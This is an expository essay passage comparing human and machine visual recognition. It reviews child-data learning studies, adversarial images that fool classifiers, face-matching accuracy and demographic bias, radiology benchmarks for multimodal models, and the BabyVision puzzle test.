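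A harder test gave a much worse result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used 863 hours of recordings from about 30 young children, and challenged other researchers to build networks that learn language from these recordings alone. Their test has more than 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar. The words, including rare ones, come from each network's own training vocabulary, but the pictures are in both realistic and cartoon styles. Guessing would score 50%. Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of network, one that matches pictures with text, as Vong's did, and one that writes descriptions. They also trained both kinds on roughly similar amounts of other material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

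| Training material | Matching network | Describing network |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Same photographs, captions shuffled | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The networks trained on the children's recordings learned almost nothing that the test could detect. Four existing models trained on huge collections from the web scored between 78.8% and 93.4%. Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what people say around a child and what is in front of the camera. When they deliberately mismatched some of the photographs and captions, scores fell, but surprisingly little. With three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the matching network still scored 61.2%. Either speech matches the view in the children's recordings even less often than the captions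 matched the photographs in that test, or something else about the recordings, such as blur or the narrow range of scenes, also hinders learning.

This result doesn't contradict Vong's, because picking out a familiar ball from a familiar home is much easier than applying a rare word to a cartoon. The networks also had less experience than a child who understands such words. Their 863 hours of recordings came in fragments from many different homes and amount to about ten weeks of waking life, at 12 hours a day. The failure shows that two standard methods learn very little language from ten weeks of recordings, but not that a full childhood of them would be too little.

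Machines have done better at learning to see than at learning words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford model trained on essentially the same recordings, with no labels or speech. During training, the model received one whole video frame and a random 10% of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. A good prediction has to combine what things look like, which the first frame shows, with how they have moved, which the scattered patches show.

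The researchers can then extract information from the model by altering its input. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and check which other parts of the predicted picture move with it. Those parts belong to the cup. The method requires no examples of correctly outlined cups.

After training on 868 hours of video, the Stanford model judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It roughly matched some specialised systems trained on large sets of hand-outlined pictures at outlining objects, and came close to the best at tracking motion. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. On a test of simple physics, the Stanford model scored close to 100% in nearly every category, while V-JEPA2, another video model, did much worse when trained on the children's recordings than in its standard version. How much a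 machine learns from a given amount of experience therefore depends heavily on the learning method.

However, the physics test was lenient, because a prediction passed if it was closer to what happened than a picture in which nothing had moved. Aw and colleagues also didn't compare the model directly with children. They assumed that people would score near the maximum and used specialised systems as a stand-in. The model also doesn't name anything, so it hasn't solved the problem that the networks failed to solve in Lin's test.

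### Why children may need less

One explanation is that babies are born with some of the necessary structure. Henry reports in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* that researchers scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds and could tell from the activity which of 12 categories of picture a baby was looking at. Even this early ability may have been learned, because by Huber's figure of 11.5 waking hours a day, a two-month-old has had nearly 700 hours of seeing, almost as much as the whole collection that Lin's team used. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* adds that even an untrained network can capture some information about objects because of how its units are connected, though training improves it considerably. Built-in assumptions can also help machines. The system in *Objects Before Words* (2026), designed to follow objects through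 a video before connecting them with words, scored 2.6 points higher than Vong's network on the same test.

Any such head start must come from evolution, which some people count as training before birth. Huber and colleagues point out that animals had to find food and avoid predators in darkness, rain and snow, and that no childhood is long enough to collect billions of pictures, so natural selection would have favoured efficient learners. On this view, comparing a child with an untrained network leaves out most of the child's training. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's trillions of connections. Evolution probably supplies a general layout and good ways of learning. Engineers give networks something similar, because they arrived at current designs by trying many and keeping those that worked.

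The way a child's vision develops may also help. Newborns have blurry, low-contrast vision, which becomes sharper and gains contrast over time. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures that improved in the same way. The networks came to rely more on shape, as people do, and the gradual improvement in contrast mattered more than the sharpening.

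Children also choose what they look at. For *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, researchers recorded where toddlers and adults looked while playing, and trained networks on the small area around each point of gaze. Twelve minutes of a toddler's play were enough for a network to learn to recognise the toys from different angles, and networks trained on adults' gaze did significantly worse. Toddlers look longer at a toy they are holding, and turn it while they look. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* found that they show themselves a narrow selection of views that suits learning about shape. The networks in the first study received only the images that resulted from toddlers' choices, so a machine may not need a body to benefit from such choices, as long as someone or something selects its data well.

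The evidence that training networks on several senses helps is mixed. Huber and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which networks trained on both sight and touch were less affected by changes of viewpoint. But in Lin's experiments, adding speech to vision gave the visual part of the network little or no benefit and often made it worse. Lin's team suspects that their networks lacked social cues. A parent who says "cup" often points or looks at the cup, and a child can follow the cue. The networks received only frames and transcribed speech, with nothing to mark which object the speaker meant. The lack of such cues is a plausible reason why naming is harder than seeing for these networks, but Lin's team did not test it.

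Huber's team also suggested that children may make some of their own training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams. If so, a count of fixations would miss some of that data. Several of these explanations could be true together, and no experiment described here measures how much each contributes. But the gaze study, the object-tracking system and the Stanford model show that better-chosen input or a better learning method can reduce the data a machine needs, so the present difference is not a fixed property of machines.

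## Images altered to fool machines

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a program get it wrong. Unlike blur or noise, the alteration is aimed at the program, and in a picture it can be too slight for people to notice.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a trained network give a wrong label of their choice, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. Such changes made AlexNet label a series of different photographs "ostrich". The puppy labelled "ostrich" that Marcus and Davis took as a symptom of missing common sense probably came from this paper.

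Random noise does much less harm than changes calculated to fool a network. When Szegedy's team covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, calculated for the network under test, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the digits altered this way also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different examples, which suggests that the errors don't come only from accidental flaws in each network. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

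### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to simple addition. Suppose that each of the n numbers in a picture shifts by a tiny amount ε, and that every shift pushes a unit's weighted sum in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of m, then

change in the sum = ε × m × n.

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.007 is less than two of the 256 brightness levels on a normal screen. With weights that average 0.01 in size, shifts that all push the sum the same way change it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, which could easily change the label. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the sum by only about 0.03 if the weights are all about equally large. So a network can label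 a very noisy picture correctly and still mislabel one whose changes are too small to see.

On this account, depth doesn't cause the weakness, and Goodfellow's team also found it in a very simple program with no layers between input and output. The program confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time with the original digits and 99% of the time with altered ones, which people could still read easily.

Deep networks do more than add, because each unit also passes its sum through another function. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks still behave almost as if they only added, since designers choose functions that make training easy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested and contradicted this assumption, finding that a network's response departed from simple addition more often along an adversarial change than along a random one. The formula shows how tiny changes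 can have a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a deep network.

### Real regularities or blind spots

Goodfellow's team concluded that networks had not learned the true concepts behind their labels. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks convincing only from the expected direction. People who argue that general AI is infeasible can use this conclusion, because someone who knows what a panda is doesn't call it a gibbon after an invisible change to the image.

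Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, replied that the networks are using real regularities in the pictures that people don't notice. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog slightly so that a trained network called it a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so nearly every picture looked mislabeled to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

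The new network labelled 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random. A network trained in the normal way scored 95.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gets 10% right. In a harder version, the researchers always gave the same wrong label to the same category, so that every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score below 10%, but this one scored 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps with ordinary photographs.

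Ilyas's team also made a training set that kept only the features used by a network that resisted attacks. Ordinary training on that set produced a much more resistant network than usual. The team called adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which features should count, such as a tail rather than a faint texture.

Their experiments refute the claim that a fooled network must be responding to nothing, but they don't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had made adversarial examples that contain no useful regularities. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the regularities are real features, arguing that a real feature, such as a tail, should also be useful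 to networks trained by other methods. Some of these regularities do mean something to people, though. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations calculated for several networks, and a frog shape appeared in what had looked like noise.

I would expect a mixture of causes to be the safest reading for now.

### What the alterations do to people

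If the alterations carry real information, people might respond to it too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave ten networks a first stage that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. The changes were visible, at up to 40 brightness levels out of 256, but left the object easy to recognise. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and participants chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

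Any alteration might make a picture harder to see, so the researchers also tested pictures to which they had added the same alteration upside down. The flipped alteration hardly affected the networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the original. In some trials neither available answer was correct. For example, people who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" were shown an aeroplane altered to make networks classify it as a dog. They chose "dog" more than half the time.

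Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version, apparently in the same 38 people. When they gave another group unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. They concede that some alterations may have covered parts of the animal that people need to see.

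Further experiments used much smaller changes, no time limit and nearly 400 people each. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. People's choices leaned the way the networks predicted on both questions, so they weren't just picking the sharper picture.

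When the changes were only two brightness levels, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when asked what a single altered picture showed. The changes evidently influence people a little but don't override what the picture shows, whereas in a network they often do. Veerabadran's team suggest several reasons for the difference, including people's richer experience, their use of vision for more than naming things, their sense of depth, and the brain's feedback connections.

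The comparison also favours people because an attacker can calculate an alteration from a network's weights but not from a human brain, so people have faced only attacks designed for machines. The closest attempt to target the brain that Veerabadran's team describe is a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to imitate face-sensitive neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, though the alterations were easy to see. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with unlimited time are really more robust or whether attacks on networks don't carry over to people.

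### Pictures that only the machine can name

Other adversarial pictures show nothing recognisable, such as an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled 48 such patterns and asked them to guess the labels. When choosing between the machine's label and a random one from the same set, people picked the machine's 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. People also beat chance in seven more experiments, which included harder choices and other kinds of picture, such as altered digits. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but noted that the limits of eyes and screens might explain this.

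In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers thought that Zhou and Firestone's results exaggerated the agreement between people and the machine. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance, which was nearly 90% when people chose from all 48 labels. But a participant could beat chance by matching the machine on just two of the 48 patterns. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half.

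Dujmović's team then offered people four labels that all suited the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and down from 49.8% with random alternatives. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels. With random alternatives, people had probably used colour and rough shape to rule out the less plausible labels. The researchers chose difficult alternatives, so 28.5% is no more neutral than 74%, but the drop shows how much the apparent agreement depends on the choices offered.

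In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested the reverse case, in which a picture changes so much that people no longer recognise it but the network still gives the original, correct label. He altered CIFAR-10 photographs by increasing amounts and asked five people to name them, with "cannot tell" as an option. They correctly named 85% of the unaltered pictures, 63% after a moderate change and 8% after the largest one. The network labelled 100% correctly at every level of change, with almost complete confidence.

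This was a small pilot with 260 judgements. Only 12 concerned the largest change, so the true figure there could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. People did about equally badly with random noise of the same strength, so the human results can't show that the special alterations made images harder to recognise than noise did.

The network scored perfectly because Borji built the pictures to keep its answer unchanged and left out any on which that failed, so the score does not show that it sees better than people. A second network, not used to make the pictures, got only 48.5% right at the largest change, which suggests that what the first network recognised was largely peculiar to it. More worryingly, two common checks based on a network's output flagged none of these pictures as unusual. People sensibly answered "cannot tell" on 83% of the most altered pictures.

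### How well defences work

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked pictures to the training set with their correct labels. In an early trial, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the attacked digits it still got wrong, the network's average confidence was 81.4%. The defence can make a network worse at recognising ordinary pictures. A small network that Borji trained this way got 45% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, where an undefended one got none. But it recognised only 74% of the unaltered versions, while the undefended network recognised all of them. The training did not protect it against his reverse attack.

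The strongest networks do much better than that. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes one that set a record by correctly naming 7,371 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers showed people the 2,629 that it got wrong. If people had named all the others correctly, they would have averaged about 90%, compared with the network's 74%. The comparison favors people, both because of that assumption and because the attacks were aimed at the network. The result is from 2024, so it doesn't show how close the best defended models of 2026 come to people.

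People also did clearly worse on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, so some attacks make a tiny photograph harder for any observer to recognize. The researchers' extrapolation suggested that networks trained on ideal pictures would also level off near 90%. Goodfellow's team pointed out in 2014 that a network with enough units can represent a function that resists these attacks, but training is not guaranteed to find that function.

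## Faces and medical scans

Almost every adult can recognise a cat or a chair, so studies that use such pictures can treat people as one group. That doesn't work for strangers' faces or medical scans, because some people are far better at recognising faces or reading scans than others, and a machine can do better than most people but worse than a few.

### Matching strangers' faces

Whitworth and Ryu's airport programs, which could fail if someone wore a hat, had to match faces to photographs of unfamiliar people. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people and four neural networks on a similar task, using the same 20 pairs of photographs. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Phillips works, the researchers chose extremely difficult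 pairs, with little control over lighting, expression or appearance. People rated on a seven-point scale how likely each pair was to show the same person, and the networks gave each pair a similarity score.

The study measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect observer scores 1. The table gives the median for each group.

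| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, who do quicker professional comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners with no training in faces | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The network from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student. One from 2016 scored 0.76, and two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, the higher of which was slightly above the median forensic examiner's score. An earlier NIST study by Phillips and others had reported that trained examiners were far more accurate than computers.

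Individual accuracy varied widely around the medians. David White, one of the researchers, said in a UNSW (2018) announcement that it ranged from about 50%, which is close to guessing, to 100%. Some of that variation must be luck, since the test had only 20 pairs, but it matters in court because a single examiner commonly presents the identification.

Averaging the ratings of two examiners improved accuracy, but averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's scores improved it more. Phillips concluded that people and networks must use different strategies. The result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because two people who use the same strategy also gain from averaging if their careless mistakes fall on different pairs of faces. Adding the network may have helped more because it was more accurate than most examiners.

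Combining a person's judgment with a face-recognition network's doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged a network's scores with existing ratings from each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, who had seen 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds each. The network alone scored 0.947. People who scored no more than 0.092 below that (at least 0.855) could still improve the result, but most people who scored lower made it worse. When the researchers included only people above this cut-off and otherwise used the network alone, the average score was 0.969. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so a new group might gain a little less. In real use the person usually makes the final decision, and people sometimes overrule a correct machine even when they know it is generally more accurate.

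### Why a sister is easier than a stranger

These scores may seem surprisingly low because people rarely fail to recognise a relative, which is a very different task from matching a stranger. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* describes an experiment in which people looked for a stranger's face among ten photographs. They got 30% of the trials wrong, even though all the pictures were full-face views taken on the same day in good light. Police and passport officers have also done poorly on matching tests.

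People recognize familiar faces much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. *More than a sum of parts* describes a study in which people matched photographs to poor security-camera images. Those who knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't were significantly less accurate with the same images. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes a 2011 experiment in which British participants sorted photographs of two Dutch celebrities by identity. They sorted each celebrity's photographs into several piles because they mistook changes in appearance for different people. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, sorted the photographs perfectly into two piles.

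One explanation is that people who see a face often learn how it varies with age, lighting, angle and mood. With a stranger they have only the photographs, so they fall back on comparing images. Experiments by Ahmed Megreya and Mike Burton, re-examined in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, provide some evidence for this. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were usually also good at matching them upside down, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 in three experiments. But their skill with strangers' faces was a poor predictor of their skill with familiar faces the right way up. If learning how a face varies helps, showing people several photographs of a stranger should help too. *Search efforts and face recognition* reviews experiments that tried this. Some found an improvement, some found none, and in others people got better at accepting true matches but worse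 at rejecting false ones.

A woman may be better than a machine at picking out her sister in a blurred picture if the machine has only one old passport photograph of the sister. Most people are no better than machines when neither has seen the face before. The woman has also seen her sister's face thousands of times, so a fair test would give the machine a similar collection of images, and none of these studies did that.

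### Searching millions of photographs

NIST also runs tests in which a program searches for one face among millions, which no person could do. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* reports that the lowest error rate with good photographs fell from about 4% to 0.2% in the five years to 2018. Companies still compete on these tests, and the largest gallery now holds 12 million people. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced top results in the latest round, though suppliers tend to publicise results that favour them.

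Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. A program makes a false negative error when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive error when it matches photographs of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, explains that false negatives depend heavily on picture quality. A photograph may fail to match because a person with dark skin was badly lit, or because the camera wasn't adjusted for a very tall traveller. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from some groups.

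For the false-positive comparison, NIST sets each program to wrongly match 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. At that setting, a program that searched a million people from the same group as the person sought, comparing faces one at a time, would wrongly match about 30 of them. It would wrongly match about 300 if its error rate for that group were ten times the average. Operators of large searches therefore need much stricter settings, and some programs don't search by comparing faces one at a time.

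A 2019 NIST study found that most face recognition programs were more accurate for some groups than for others, and that false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several programs from Asian developers did not show such a large gap between Asian and white faces, which fits the explanation that the gap comes from training data. People are also usually worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have seen less of.

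A low error rate in a laboratory doesn't guarantee good decisions outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. People could have caught the program's false match by watching the video.

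Even specialists find it hard to check the possible matches that face recognition software suggests. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* used a test modelled on the work of passport officers who review lists of these matches. Forensic examiners scored 69% and seven super-recognisers 76%, compared with 46% for students.

### Radiology's Last Exam

General multimodal models did much worse against specialists when first tested on difficult medical scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. Exact answers scored one point, and partly correct answers scored half a point.

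Radiologists averaged 83% accuracy and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). In the part of the study that compared reasoning settings, moving GPT-5 from the lowest to the highest increased its time per case from about 10 seconds to 66, but raised its accuracy only from 25% to 26%.

Some of GPT-5's mistakes were perceptual. It missed a swelling at the end of one patient's ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and reported cysts in normal kidneys. Others came later in its reasoning, as when it described several abnormalities in a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

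The cases were far from typical, because two radiologists had picked them for their difficulty and kept only those with one clear answer that the image alone could settle. This probably favoured radiologists, since the selectors would have left out any case they could not diagnose themselves. But nobody received the patient's history, which a radiologist would normally have.

Two months later the gap had narrowed. In an update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same researchers reported that the new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a high reasoning setting. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

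Gemini 3.0 Pro may not have overtaken the trainees, despite the paper's title. The original study also gives the trainees' accuracy by type of scan, as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average about 56%, which is inconsistent with the overall score of 45%. If 56% is right, the model was roughly level with the trainees. With four trainees and 50 cases, the exact order would be uncertain anyway.

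### Knowing when not to answer

The researchers released a larger test in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that each reader had to rate its confidence and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

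Human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the strongest models, led by Gemini 3 Pro, were nearly level with the experts.

The scoring rule can turn a small gap in accuracy into a large gap in points. At ten points a case, a reader who gets 60% of 200 cases right and is fully confident every time gains 1,200 points and loses 800, leaving 400. A second reader who gets the same 60% right but says "I don't know" to the other cases keeps all 1,200. By this measure, the models' main weakness was that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and the researchers thought several would have scored much better if they had said "I don't know" more often.

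Doctors can be overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, describes an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but remained very confident. The models were tested on different X-rays, so this doesn't show that the professionals did worse.

Newer tests still show errors in the models' reading of scans. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases and concluded that the models stop reading an image once they have found one abnormality. Radiologists make the same error, which they call satisfaction of search. Each case contained something known to defeat simple pattern matching, so the results don't show how often the systems fail on ordinary scans. In an example from *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged five of six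 possible findings on a CT scan correctly but missed a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. The researchers couldn't rule out that the reference answer was wrong.

Radiologists' advantage may depend on whether they have trained for the particular task. RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists and four multimodal models tried to tell real X-rays from AI-generated ones, which radiologists don't normally learn to do. The radiologists averaged 75% once they knew fakes were present. Their years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. On one set of images, individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92%, and the models between 57% and 85%.

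### Systems built for one kind of scan

Developers have also built systems only for radiology, but these don't always do better than general models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Harrison.ai, cites a study in which the company's earlier model reported things that weren't there in 5.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5, a general model. Two other systems built for medical images did so in 19.3% and 53.8% of cases. In a separate evaluation, reviewers judged 65.4% of the Harrison model's draft reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

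The best evidence for a narrow system comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. The software sorted scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists look for cancer.

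The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors find between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases compared with 93. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases, so although Kohli's *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, the safer conclusion is that the AI procedure was no worse. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer.

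The trial compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that the software would do better alone. It does show that a system can be useful for recognition without being general, since a program that reads mammograms can't diagnose appendicitis.

A defender of the argument against general AI could reasonably set such programs aside and compare people only with general models. But the people who beat those models on the 50 scans were radiologists with years of training. Datta's team did not test untrained adults, who would presumably have named very few of the diagnoses, so the models probably do better than most people on that task. Whether people recognise things that computers get wrong, as the first premise claims, therefore depends on the task, the people and the machine being compared.

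## Simple visual puzzles given to multimodal models

The multimodal models of 2026 still fail many of the puzzles in children's activity books, such as following one line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a pile. Unlike reading medical scans, solving these puzzles takes no specialist training. They are now the best evidence that people, including children, can see things that computers can't.

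### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 388 questions, each with its own picture, meant to measure visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. The team used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to define 22 types of puzzle and pick about 100 sample pictures. They then searched the web for similar pictures, found around 4,000 candidates, and removed any that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of why the answer was right. The team kept a question only if two experts agreed on both the answer and the reasoning.

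The puzzles fall into four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, picturing solid objects, and finding the rule behind a pattern. About a third are multiple choice. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions. Each model answered them three times, using its highest reasoning setting if it had one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the puzzle types.

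| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Counting blocks in a pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Rotated patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Logical patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

The other models did worse overall. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, and the best model with freely downloadable weights scored 22.2%. Each question type has fewer than 18 questions on average, so the scores for individual types are imprecise, but the overall gap is far too large to be sampling error.

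Chen's team gave a shorter test of 20 questions to children from one school, 20 at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12). The children had a 45-minute class period to take it. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the team's chart of 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, GPT-5.2 about 20% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12%.

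Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, but the three-year-olds averaged 40%, so they typically got most of the questions wrong. Each question was worth five points, so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by about one question and trailed the six-year-olds by about four. The test is too short to establish a model's mental age, but it does support the finding that most of these models did worse than small children and all of them did much worse than twelve-year-olds.

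Eunice Yiu and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024 with KiVA, a set of visual analogies. Children aged three to five saw an object change, for example by turning or doubling in number, and had to apply the same change to another object. The models of the time could usually tell what kind of feature had changed, but were worse than the children at working out how it had changed and applying that change to a new object.

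### Losing a line at a crossing

One BabyVision puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined to a coloured rubbish bin by a winding line. The lines cross, and the cup's leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one.

Gemini 3 Pro matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue one. In its written reasoning, it followed the line from the cup left and down the outside of the tangle, then along the bottom and up to the green bin, but at some crossing on that route it had switched to a different line. It then traced the apple core to the blue bin and assigned the remaining line to the newspaper.

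People rarely make this mistake, because at a crossing they see which branch carries on smoothly. A verbal description such as "it goes down, then left" may fit both branches. And because one wrong turn is usually enough to spoil the answer, small errors add up quickly. Suppose that a model takes the right branch 95% of the time. Its chance of getting through ten crossings without a mistake is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

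and with 20 crossings the chance falls to 0.36. A model can therefore be right about nearly every part of a picture and still fail most puzzles of this type.

Chen's team blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think the models turn a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language expresses badly. The conversion preserves "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an outline or the position of a crossing. This would also make it hard to count a pile of blocks, which requires keeping track of the hidden blocks that hold up the visible ones.

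Models that convert a picture into a series of numbers don't use a caption, so this can't be literally true of them. The claim has to be that those numbers, or the reasoning that follows, preserve mainly what a person would put into words. The scores fit that idea fairly well. Models did best on patterns with an easily stated rule, such as "turn it a quarter of the way round", and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 reached 70% on rotated patterns.

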